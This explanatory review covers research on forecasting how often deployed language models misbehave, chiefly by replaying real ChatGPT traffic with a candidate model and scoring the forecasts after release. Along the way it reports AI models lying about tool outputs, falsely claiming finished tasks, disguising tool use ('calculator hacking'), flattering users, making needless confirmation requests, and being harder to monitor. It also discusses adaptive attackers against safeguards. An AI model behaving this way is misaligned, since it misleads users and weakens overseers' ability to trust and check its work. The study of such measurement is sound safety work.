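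If a developer knows that queries above any high score are at most ten times as common in use as in the test, they can roughly correct for the difference by forecasting for ten times as many queries. In the invented example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.017 to 0.065. This correction doesn't work if the test distribution contains no queries of the risky type.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better predictor can't solve this when common queries carry little information about rare ones. They propose instead training the candidate model so that its riskiest replies follow the line extrapolated from its ordinary replies. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment, and a gentler version cut it 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts. Without a safeguard in the training, though, the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over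 0.5, so the model became more predictable by becoming less safe. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, and only on kinds of query that they could anticipate.

### Attackers who adapt, and queries from past use

The method of Jones and colleagues depends most on stability, because it assumes outright that test queries and deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution. Its targets are narrow by construction, and it needs far less data than a predictor that learns from one release to the next, because each test query is a separate case and no earlier models are required.

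Attackers break both parts of that assumption. An attacker who gets a refusal changes the query and tries again, so each attempt depends on the last, and the attempts move towards queries the model handles badly. An attacker can also repeat a promising query. In the invented example, sending the worst of 100,000 queries 100 times gives roughly a four in five chance of at least one success. If the attacker then publishes that query, it goes from being one in 100,000 to being common. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse experiments to attackers who don't adapt, and leave the effect of adaptation to later work.

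One alternative is to search for the worst queries during testing. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss others because it covers the wrong queries. But finding an effective attack is still good evidence against a reassuring forecast, since attackers will be searching too.

Jones and colleagues hope that, for many kinds of risk, past queries are representative of future ones, so a developer can build the test set from earlier usage or a small beta test. This is plausible for behaviour that users trigger by accident, such as bad advice in response to a common question, because a developer with a popular product has a huge and varied record of such questions. It is much less plausible for misuse, because past attacks were aimed at older models and a beta test may attract few serious attackers. Neither source can include requests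 that people will make only once a new model can fulfil them. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a beta test doesn't account for changes over time.

They also suggest continuing to forecast after release, using live traffic to update the line and estimate how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. This accounts for gradual changes in what users ask. Because the forecast tracks elicitation probabilities instead of counting incidents, it could give a warning before the first failure if less effective versions of an attack reach the model before one that works.

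## Forecasts checked against real traffic after release

Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts only against deployments built from the same pool of queries. OpenAI has its models' test scores from before release and real conversations from after, so it can compare a forecast with what users encountered. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, then counted how often it did.

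The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, all "Thinking" versions that reason before they reply. About 200,000 conversations came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 between 12 and 26 March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, help with violent crime and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

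### Forecasting from test scores

The baseline that Williams and colleagues fitted to three past models' test scores covers the nine kinds of content in the Challenging Prompts. For each kind, the line is

$$\ln q = \alpha \ln x + \beta$$

where $x$ is the percentage of test prompts a model fails and $q$ is its incidence per 100,000 replies. The calculation for hate, with the published rounded figures, goes as follows.

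| Model | Test failures $x$ | $\ln x$ | Real rate $q$ | $\ln q$ | Rate on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 2.46 | 11.4 | 2.43 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 2.77 | 38.0 | 3.64 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 0.74 | 17.8 | 2.88 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 1.74 | 39.0 (not used in the fit) | | 19.0 |

Least squares gives a slope $\alpha$ of 0.16 and an intercept $\beta$ of 2.67. For GPT-5.4, $\ln q$ is then 0.16 × 1.74 + 2.67, or about 2.94, so the predicted rate is about 19 per 100,000. The real rate was about twice that.

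The slope is 0.16, so doubling the test failure rate raises the forecast by only 12%. The forecast for GPT-5.4 therefore stays close to the geometric mean of the three past rates, 19.8, almost regardless of how the model does on the test. The line also poorly fits the data it was fitted to, missing by a factor of 1.9 for GPT-5 and 1.7 for GPT-5.1.

A forecast based on three points should have a very wide margin of error. If errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, as is usually assumed, even a 50% prediction interval runs from about 7 to 50 per 100,000, so the real rate of 39.0 was unsurprising. A 95% interval runs from about one reply in a billion to every reply, which is too wide to be useful to the developer.

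The line fails in another way for "non-violent wrongdoing" (helping with illegal acts that involve no physical violence). GPT-5.4 failed none of the test prompts in this category, and zero has no logarithm. Williams and colleagues therefore count $K$ failures in $N$ prompts as a rate of $(K + \tfrac{1}{2})/(N + 1)$, a standard correction called Jeffreys smoothing. The forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

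The forecast for a perfect score depends largely on the number of test prompts. With 300 prompts, a perfect score counts as a failure rate of 0.17%, and the line gives about 0.7. With 3,000, it counts as 0.017%, and the line gives about 0.1. Both failure rates are far below the range of the three past scores, 7.7% to 16.3%.

The scores also change after publication. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported failure rates for GPT-5.2 of 7.7% for non-violent wrongdoing and 2.1% for hate. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported 0.7% and 7.3% for the same model. OpenAI says it rescores the latest version of each older model and that the tests vary somewhat. GPT-5.4 scored 5.7% for hate in both documents, so it looks worse than GPT-5.2 by the March figures and better by the April ones. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's 13.2% failure rate for hate in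 the April card to requests to translate offensive text, which doesn't violate its policies.

### Replaying conversations with the new model

Deployment simulation avoids the shortage of past models because each replayed conversation is a separate case. It has five steps.

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
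2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix the grader's instructions for each. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction and how close the forecast came.

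The simulation takes the shares $p_k$ in the weighted sum for incidence from the old model's users and measures the failure rates $f_k$ on the candidate model. It replays only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the candidate over several exchanges. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

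The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rules in a public archive so that it couldn't quietly choose a more flattering analysis later. The team dates the first version to 6 March 2026 and says it preceded the release. The system card is dated 5 March, but either way the forecasts came before the traffic they covered. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The behaviours, measurement period and statistical tests stayed the same, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

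The main results are therefore forecasts made without knowledge of the outcome, but after the release decision. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

### How close the forecasts came

The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for 10 of the 20 behaviours. The regression forecast for hate differs slightly from the one in the worked example because Williams and colleagues used exact, smoothed counts.

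| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Line through test scores | Simulation | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | none | 127.2 | 322.3 |
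| Lying about tools | 65.0 | none | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | none | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | none | 22.6 | 17.6 |

Across 60 pairs of simulated and real rates (20 behaviours at each of three releases), the correlation was 0.91 on the logarithmic scale. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

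As in the conflict study, the correlation mostly reflects which behaviours are always common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with actual rates of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, which contain no information about the new model. A more demanding measure is the correlation between predicted and actual *changes* from GPT-5.2's rates, which is about 0.4 for all 20 behaviours and 0.7 without calculator hacking. The simulation therefore predicts some of the change, but one large error can hide much of this in the correlation.

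The results for direction are better evidence. Among the nine kinds of content that the Challenging Prompts cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the test scores predicted 7. Three of the test's six misses were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test gave no direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the test in 7 of 10. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the test in 16.

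In a forum post, Williams and colleagues present the 12-of-13 result as a finding of the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 changes occurred at that release. The other nine come from the retrospective forecasts. The simulation got all four of the GPT-5.4 changes right.

### Why repeating the last rate is hard to beat

The results don't support the first registered hypothesis, that simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than reusing GPT-5.2's rates. Simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur about two thirds of the time (p = 0.66).

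The average depends on the scoring rule. If a forecast gives a behaviour probability $p$ and the behaviour actually occurs in a share $q$ of replies, the loss per reply is

$$-\left[\, q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p) \,\right]$$

A lower loss means the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. Errors on common behaviours add much more to the loss than errors on rare ones. A twofold error in the forecast for fabricated facts, at 322 per 100,000, adds about 70 times as much as the same error for extremism, at 4.6 per 100,000.

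Four behaviours largely decide the comparison. The simulation did much worse than the old rate on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, slightly worse on concealing uncertainty, and much better on lying about tools. The differences on the other 16 nearly cancel out. The result was therefore sensitive to a copying error in which the team registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, making the old rate look like a poor forecast. With the wrong number, the simulation did better on average, though not significantly (p = 0.20). Recalculating the losses shows that correcting the number accounts for the entire shift in the average.

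Forecasting that a behaviour's rate will stay the same is hard to beat when the rate changes little. If the true rate rises from 50 to 60, the old rate is off by a factor of 1.2. A simulation that is typically off by a factor of 1.5 does worse, even though it gives the developer some information about the new model. For GPT-5.4, the median behaviour changed by a factor of about 1.5, which is also the simulation's median error, so neither method had a clear advantage.

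Williams and colleagues point out that simulation was a more accurate forecast than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 that changed less. This grouping favours simulation in the first group, because the old rate is a bad forecast for any behaviour whose rate changed a lot, and it favours the old rate in the second. A developer also can't group behaviours this way before release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change a lot.

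A developer can combine the two methods by simulating both the old and new models, then multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one. For harassment, the simulated rate fell 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. Across the nine kinds of content with published figures, the combined method has a median error of 1.25, against about 1.5 for direct simulation and 1.4 for the old rate. This comparison was made in hindsight on only nine cases, so it is only a reason to try the method on future releases.

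### Two behaviours that involve tools

The simulation did best at predicting lies about tools (misstating a tool's output or inventing results). GPT-5.2 did this 65 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 207. A developer relying on GPT-5.2's rate would have missed this threefold increase, and the Challenging Prompts don't cover the behaviour.

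The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the disguised use of the browsing tool for arithmetic. It predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 per 100,000 to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate would have been more accurate.

Before release, the two forecasts would have looked equally credible. Both came from the same conversations and predicted a large change in how the model uses tools. Williams and colleagues attribute the calculator-hacking error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, and they acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can currently rely on the method.

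### Simulation against test scores

The second registered hypothesis was that simulation would beat the line fitted to test scores. It did so for six of the nine kinds of content, with a p-value of 0.047.

The figure of 0.047 comes from a *sign-flip test*. If the two methods were equally good, each of the nine differences in loss would be equally likely to favour either method. Reversing the signs in every combination gives $2^9 = 512$ possible results, and 24 of these (24/512) are at least as favourable to simulation as the real result.

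Williams and colleagues say that this result should not count as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below the conventional limit of 0.05. After seeing the outcomes, they found an error in how they had calculated the baseline. Correcting it made the baseline stronger and raised the p-value from 0.006. The test also treats the nine kinds of content as independent evidence, but they all come from one release of one model. Hate and harassment, for instance, probably respond to the same changes in training.

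Much of the simulation's lead comes from how the line treats test failure rates of zero. GPT-5.4 failed no test prompts on non-violent wrongdoing or extremism, and these two categories account for about 60% of the total difference in loss. Nearly all the rest comes from sexual content, where the line sloped the wrong way. A developer could build a better predictor from the same test scores, for example by limiting how far a forecast may depart from the last known rate.

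For these nine kinds of content, even ignoring the test scores and repeating GPT-5.2's rates would have produced a much lower total loss than the line relating test scores to use, which was fitted to only three past models. Fitting the line to more releases might reverse that, but only if OpenAI kept the tests and graders the same across them.

### Looking for new kinds of misbehaviour

A forecast for 20 known behaviours doesn't cover one that nobody has thought of. The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in about 3 or more of every 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic.

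The threshold follows from the sample size. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations they sampled. A behaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They also assumed there were at most ten new behaviours, so the chance of missing at least one through sampling error is at most 5%.

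The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but an audit that missed subtler behaviour would have given the same result. How reassuring the result is depends on whether the audit catches everything that appears ten times, and the evidence for that is one case. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the team later ran the audit on a simulated release of that model, it found the behaviour. But calculator hacking was relatively common, and Williams and colleagues call this only limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

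The result for GPT-5.4 doesn't show that simulation can reveal new behaviour before release either, because no new behaviour is known to have appeared. Even with a perfect audit, a behaviour just below the threshold could occur about 28,600 times a day in a product that gives a billion daily replies.

### Which conversations, and whose graders

The forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. Besides the exclusions for privacy and file attachments, Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees and Codex, the company's coding agent. People might well choose a temporary chat for requests they don't want on record, so misuse could be more common there than in the conversations studied. All four models also belong to one series, and each was a fairly modest step from the last. Williams and colleagues say their results aren't evidence that the method would still work if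 models' abilities changed suddenly.

GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies, both simulated and real, so a constant bias affects both counts and largely cancels out when they are compared. The rates themselves are still biased. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools, a forecast can match the measured rate almost exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

Every author works for OpenAI and was assessing its models, and nobody outside the company has the conversations needed to repeat the study. Outsiders can use public collections of chats as a rougher substitute. The public registration and the team's openness about its mistakes give some protection against bias. Both errors the team corrected had made simulation look better than it was.

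### Forecasts in later system cards

Williams and colleagues argue in their forum post that safety evaluations "should be forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses". OpenAI has published forecasts alongside several releases but has mostly not published scorecards afterwards.

The GPT-5.4 system card gave simulated rates for 11 kinds of disallowed content. Williams and colleagues later measured the real rates, and ten of the simulated rates were too low.

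| Content | Forecast in the system card, per 100,000 | Real rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 47.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 46.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 20.1 | 39.0 |
| Unhealthy emotional reliance | 9.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 22.9 | 15.9 |

OpenAI had expected the forecasts to be too high rather than too low, because the simulation left out the product's other safeguards. It also took the forecasts as a sign that very significant increases were unlikely. In the later count, hate and emotional reliance had more than doubled, and extremist content had risen more than fivefold from a very low base.

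The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI probably changed how it measured the behaviour between the card and the later study. Their figures for GPT-5.2 also differ (27.1 in the card against 17.8 in the study for hate). But the forecasts that OpenAI published in the card at release were less accurate than the improved ones from April. The forecast for sexual content, for instance, went from 47.1 to 92.1.

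In April, the GPT-5.5 system card forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 replies. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned of "significant biases". The company also forecast more fabricated facts than for GPT-5.4, but suspected false alarms caused by the software that removes personal details from conversations. Nobody has published a check of these forecasts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had changed the simulation so much by July that it couldn't fairly compare the forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. OpenAI says it will prioritise making such checks possible in future.

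In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecasts harassment in 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is less than a sixth of the forecast for GPT-5.5, yet OpenAI expected the two models to produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall, and it doesn't list harassment among the significant changes. Most of the drop therefore presumably comes from a change in measurement. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the card, thezvi welcomes the attention to real traffic but complains that many figures can't be compared with those in earlier cards. Even if OpenAI defines the target precisely each time, a target that changes between releases isn't narrow in the sense a predictor needs.

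OpenAI improved some of its reporting with GPT-5.6 Sol. It compared one simulation with another, rather than with real traffic, so errors that affect both simulations should largely cancel. It also published a check of the simulation. When it used GPT-5.5 to replay that model's own past conversations, the median rate differed from the real one by a factor of 1.2, mostly within what chance would produce.

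The card reports two statistically significant changes: sexual content rose from about 50 to 70 per 100,000, and harmful mental-health replies fell from about 30 to 20. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for testing many categories. With ten categories, up to one apparent change would be expected by chance. OpenAI judged that the rate of sexual content was still low enough for release.

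In August, OpenAI updated the ChatGPT versions of these models. For disallowed content, the update's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives only scores on Challenging Prompts, without simulated rates or a check of the July forecasts. It does describe a case where a test result did not match real use. The updated Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a self-harm test in which another model plays a difficult user, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model online. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

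For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its employees' Codex tasks. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a Futurum Group analyst's account of the system card, reports that Astra produced about half as many high-severity misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra has lower monitorability than Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect misbehaviour from Astra's written reasoning. Some of the decrease in warnings could therefore be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour, unless OpenAI has checked that it works equally well on both models.

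## Experiments that change the inputs, the tools or the age of the data

A forecast may differ from a behaviour's rate in real traffic because users sent different requests than before, or because the test environment differed from the product. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one part of a test and keeping the rest the same.

### Replaying a model on its own traffic

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 came from replaying conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. After the release, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself, in the same test environment. This gave them three rates for each behaviour: the forecast from the old traffic ($r_{\text{old}}$), the simulated rate on the model's own traffic ($r_{\text{own}}$) and the real rate ($r_{\text{real}}$). The error of the forecast is then a product of two factors:

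$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{real}}} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{own}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{own}}}{r_{\text{real}}}$$

The two simulations in the ratio $r_{\text{old}}/r_{\text{own}}$ differ only in their inputs, so this ratio measures the error from the inputs. The ratio $r_{\text{own}}/r_{\text{real}}$ measures the error from the environment. The two errors can cancel. For example, if the old traffic doubles a rate and the environment halves it, the forecast equals the real rate despite both errors.

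For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software that serves users. They have since fixed this.

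OpenAI calls the result good news because it expects a test environment to be easier to improve than a forecast of what users will ask. A developer can also look for environment errors before a release by replaying its current model on that model's own traffic. The developer can measure the error from inputs only after people have used the new model. But this check can miss an environment fault that appears only when the new model does something the current one doesn't.

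The finding concerns the worst errors at one release, and several of the 20 behaviours involve tools. Inputs seem to have mattered more for disallowed content when GPT-5.2 was released. Williams and colleagues don't publish a split for that release, but their table of simulated and real rates is enough to calculate one. The table doesn't show which traffic each simulation used, so the calculation below assumes that the rate listed for GPT-5.2 as the older model in a pair comes from GPT-5.2's own traffic. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

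| Content | GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.1's traffic | GPT-5.2 on its own traffic | Real rate | Error from inputs | Error from environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 | 2.7 times | 1.1 times |
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 | 4.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Hate | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 | 1.9 times | 1.2 times |
| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
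| Non-violent wrongdoing | 22.3 | 19.7 | 13.2 | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |

The error from inputs is the larger of the two for seven of the nine kinds of content at this release, and for five of the nine at the release of GPT-5.1. Some of the counts are very small, and OpenAI may have changed its software between simulations, which would make a software error look like an error from inputs. Still, the figures may explain why GPT-5.2's sexual content rose by two thirds when the simulation had predicted a fall. GPT-5.2 produced little of it in conversations that had begun with GPT-5.1 and much more in those that had begun with GPT-5.2.

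One possible reason is that a replayed conversation contains the earlier model's replies as well as the user's messages. If GPT-5.2 goes along with a role-play for longer, its conversations will reach points that GPT-5.1's never reached. A developer couldn't fix this by using more recent traffic, because the new model creates the new inputs.

### The same claim as a question or a statement

Inputs can also change in ways that a list of topics would not show. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied *sycophancy*. This is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them instead of engaging critically. They took 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements with the same content. Some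 statements made the claim or its opposite outright, and others put "I believe", "I am convinced" or "the user believes" in front of it.

GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered the 440 prompts ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded every reply from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, for a total of up to 15. Questions drew almost no sycophancy, and statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Read as a share of the 15-point scale, that is about 3.6 points, and it doesn't mean that an extra 24% of replies were sycophantic. Sycophancy also rose with the user's apparent certainty, and it was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

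Questions and statements act as two kinds of input with very different values of $f_k$ in the weighted sum for incidence. A test with a larger share of questions than real traffic would therefore make a model look less sycophantic than it is in use, even if the topics were the same. The study doesn't measure how often real users phrase their input as questions or as statements.

A developer who knows about this difference can reweight the test results to match the real mix. But nobody would think to record the share of questions until an experiment like this one had shown that it matters. A representative sample of real conversations has the right mix even if nobody has identified the relevant feature, as long as users keep writing in the same way.

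Sonnet 4.5 gave systematically higher scores than GPT-5 when grading. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the paper, also called *Ask Don't Tell*, reports that topic had only a small effect on the scores and that the choice of grader had a much larger one. Dubois and colleagues account for the difference between graders in their analysis, and the gap between questions and statements appeared with both graders. However, all the prompts were synthetic single messages and the models had to answer in 150 to 200 words, so the gap could be larger or smaller in real conversations.

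The researchers also changed the system prompt. Telling a model to restate the user's claim as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it to respond without being sycophantic. One line in a system prompt can therefore noticeably change a model's behaviour while the model and its users stay the same, which makes changes in real traffic harder to explain.

### Drift while the model stays the same

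Williams and colleagues measured how much misbehaviour rates varied from week to week during the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They excluded weeks with little data, as well as GPT-5.4, for which they had only two weeks of data. The median variation within a deployment was greater than the median change from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were greater.

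Taken at face value, this means a typical behaviour's rate depends more on the week than on the model. A forecast that is accurate for the third week after release could then be wrong for the tenth. The rule that each rate will stay the same also becomes less clear, because its forecast depends on which weeks of the old model's traffic the developer averages.

Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments. If a rate rises in November, the cause may be a change in what users ask or in the system prompt, and the weekly figures can't separate the two. Replaying one fixed set of conversations under each version of the system prompt would isolate the effect of the prompt, and replaying each week's conversations under one fixed version would isolate the effect of changes in what users ask.

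Chance probably accounts for some of the variation too. The sample for GPT-5 has about 200,000 conversations over roughly 14 weeks. If the weekly rates come from this sample, each week has around 14,000 conversations, and a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear once or twice a week. A rise from one case to two could easily happen by chance, and it would double the weekly rate. Averages over a whole deployment are much less noisy, so comparing the two kinds of variation directly exaggerates the drift.

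Williams and colleagues based their forecasts on a sample from a long stretch of past traffic, which covers more kinds of conversation and is less sensitive to seasonal habits. They now think the most recent traffic might have been better. Blattman and colleagues faced the same trade-off in their work on violence, where longer records provided more data but made it harder to keep background conditions stable. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI warned that its estimates reflect a particular point in time, and that both the traffic and its own internal processing change over time.

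### Conversations from 2023 and 2024

An experiment with much older conversations gives an idea of how quickly the data become less useful. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used, which contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with the real rates in ChatGPT.

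The mean error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for simulations based on recent ChatGPT traffic. Simulations using WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given way in 63.9% of comparisons, a modest improvement over the 50% expected from guessing. An outside auditor could use WildChat to learn which failures are common and which are rare, but would often be wrong about whether a new model is better than the last.

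Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who also worked on the original study, report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* on a larger version of the experiment. Some of their figures are noticeably worse than the original study's. The errors below are for misaligned behaviours such as lying about tools, with and without giving the grader the model's written reasoning, which outside auditors usually can't see.

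| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Behaviours tracked in the whole study | 20 | 19 |
| Mean error when the grader sees the reasoning | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Mean error when it doesn't | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences to the two additional models, o3 and GPT-5. If nothing else had changed, those two would need an average error of about 5.3 to raise the overall mean from 2.5 to 3.6. That would be surprising, because they are the oldest of the five models and so the closest in time to WildChat. The lists of behaviours also differ slightly. For example, the post includes help with biological threats, and the paper includes evaluation awareness.

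In both versions, hiding the reasoning made the average only somewhat worse, and Williams and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant. But for one behaviour, concealing uncertainty, the error was about three times as large without the reasoning, presumably because a grader can't tell that a model was unsure if it sees only a confident answer.

WildChat did worst on behaviours connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Sheahan and Carroll put six behaviours in this group, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report that "raw" errors were about 37 times larger for these six than for the rest.

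That number can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6 in the table. The 3.6 covers eight behaviours, six of them agentic. An error factor is never below 1, so if those six averaged 37 or more, the mean for all eight would be at least 28. Sheahan and Carroll don't define "raw", but it may mean that they left out the smoothing used elsewhere. Without smoothing, a behaviour that hardly appears in one data set can produce a very large ratio. Using a measure that allows for small counts, they also found significantly larger errors for the six agentic behaviours, so the claim that WildChat is worse for agentic behaviour is better supported than the figure of 37.

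A plausible reason is that most of the WildChat conversations in the experiment were short. About two thirds contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% are a single greeting, which gives a model little opportunity to misreport a long piece of work. The real rates in the comparison also came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so the experiment doesn't show how well WildChat would predict rates for Codex.

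The experiment changes both the age and the source of the data. WildChat users were volunteers who knew that others would read their messages, and they used a different website. To isolate the effect of age, OpenAI would have to replay ChatGPT conversations from 2023, 2024 and 2025 with the same model and compare the errors. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, because its conversations were originally with OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues raise this possibility but do not resolve it.

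### Agreement with Petri's ranking

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They collected the models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of behaviours to check for. Each model's score was the share of its replies in which GPT-5.4 found nothing misaligned.

They compared the resulting order with one from Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025. In Petri, an auditor model simulates a scenario and tries over several messages to get the model under test to misbehave. Another model then scores the conversation. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, gives examples of scenarios, such as a shopping assistant for the dark web or an AI that will be shut down unless it harms people. He considers this kind of automated audit the best available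 measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one.

Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973. Of the 55 possible pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both rankings. This close agreement is surprising because one test consisted largely of brief everyday chats and the other of invented high-stakes scenarios.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Everyday conversations may reveal a general disposition that also determines how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case both tests measure general quality and give little information about rare, serious misbehaviour. They don't know which is right. The first would make cheap tests on public data much more valuable, while the second would make Petri's overall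 score less informative about the dangers Petri was built to find.

Release dates could also account for much of the agreement. Newer models generally do better in both rankings, and any two measures with that trend will put old and new models in a similar order. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would be a harder test, but eleven models allow few such comparisons.

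An OpenAI model acting as judge might favour other OpenAI models. To check for bias, Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with o3, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so OpenAI's judges could still share a preference. The ranking also uses no real traffic from the other companies' models, so it shows that one test agrees with another, whereas the earlier WildChat results compare a test with use.

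### Simulating the tools

The environment is also hardest to copy in agentic work. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files, servers and earlier actions, so it is often impossible to rebuild everything exactly. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems instead would risk the harm that the test is supposed to anticipate, such as leaking private data.

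Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, make up the results of the tool calls. They worked with about 120,000 trajectories (complete records of an agent's steps) from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. GPT-5.4 had produced the originals, and GPT-5.5 was the candidate model that replayed the final stage of each. The simulator could draw on four sources:

- the original trajectory, so that a repeated tool call could get the same result as before
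- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could actually run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

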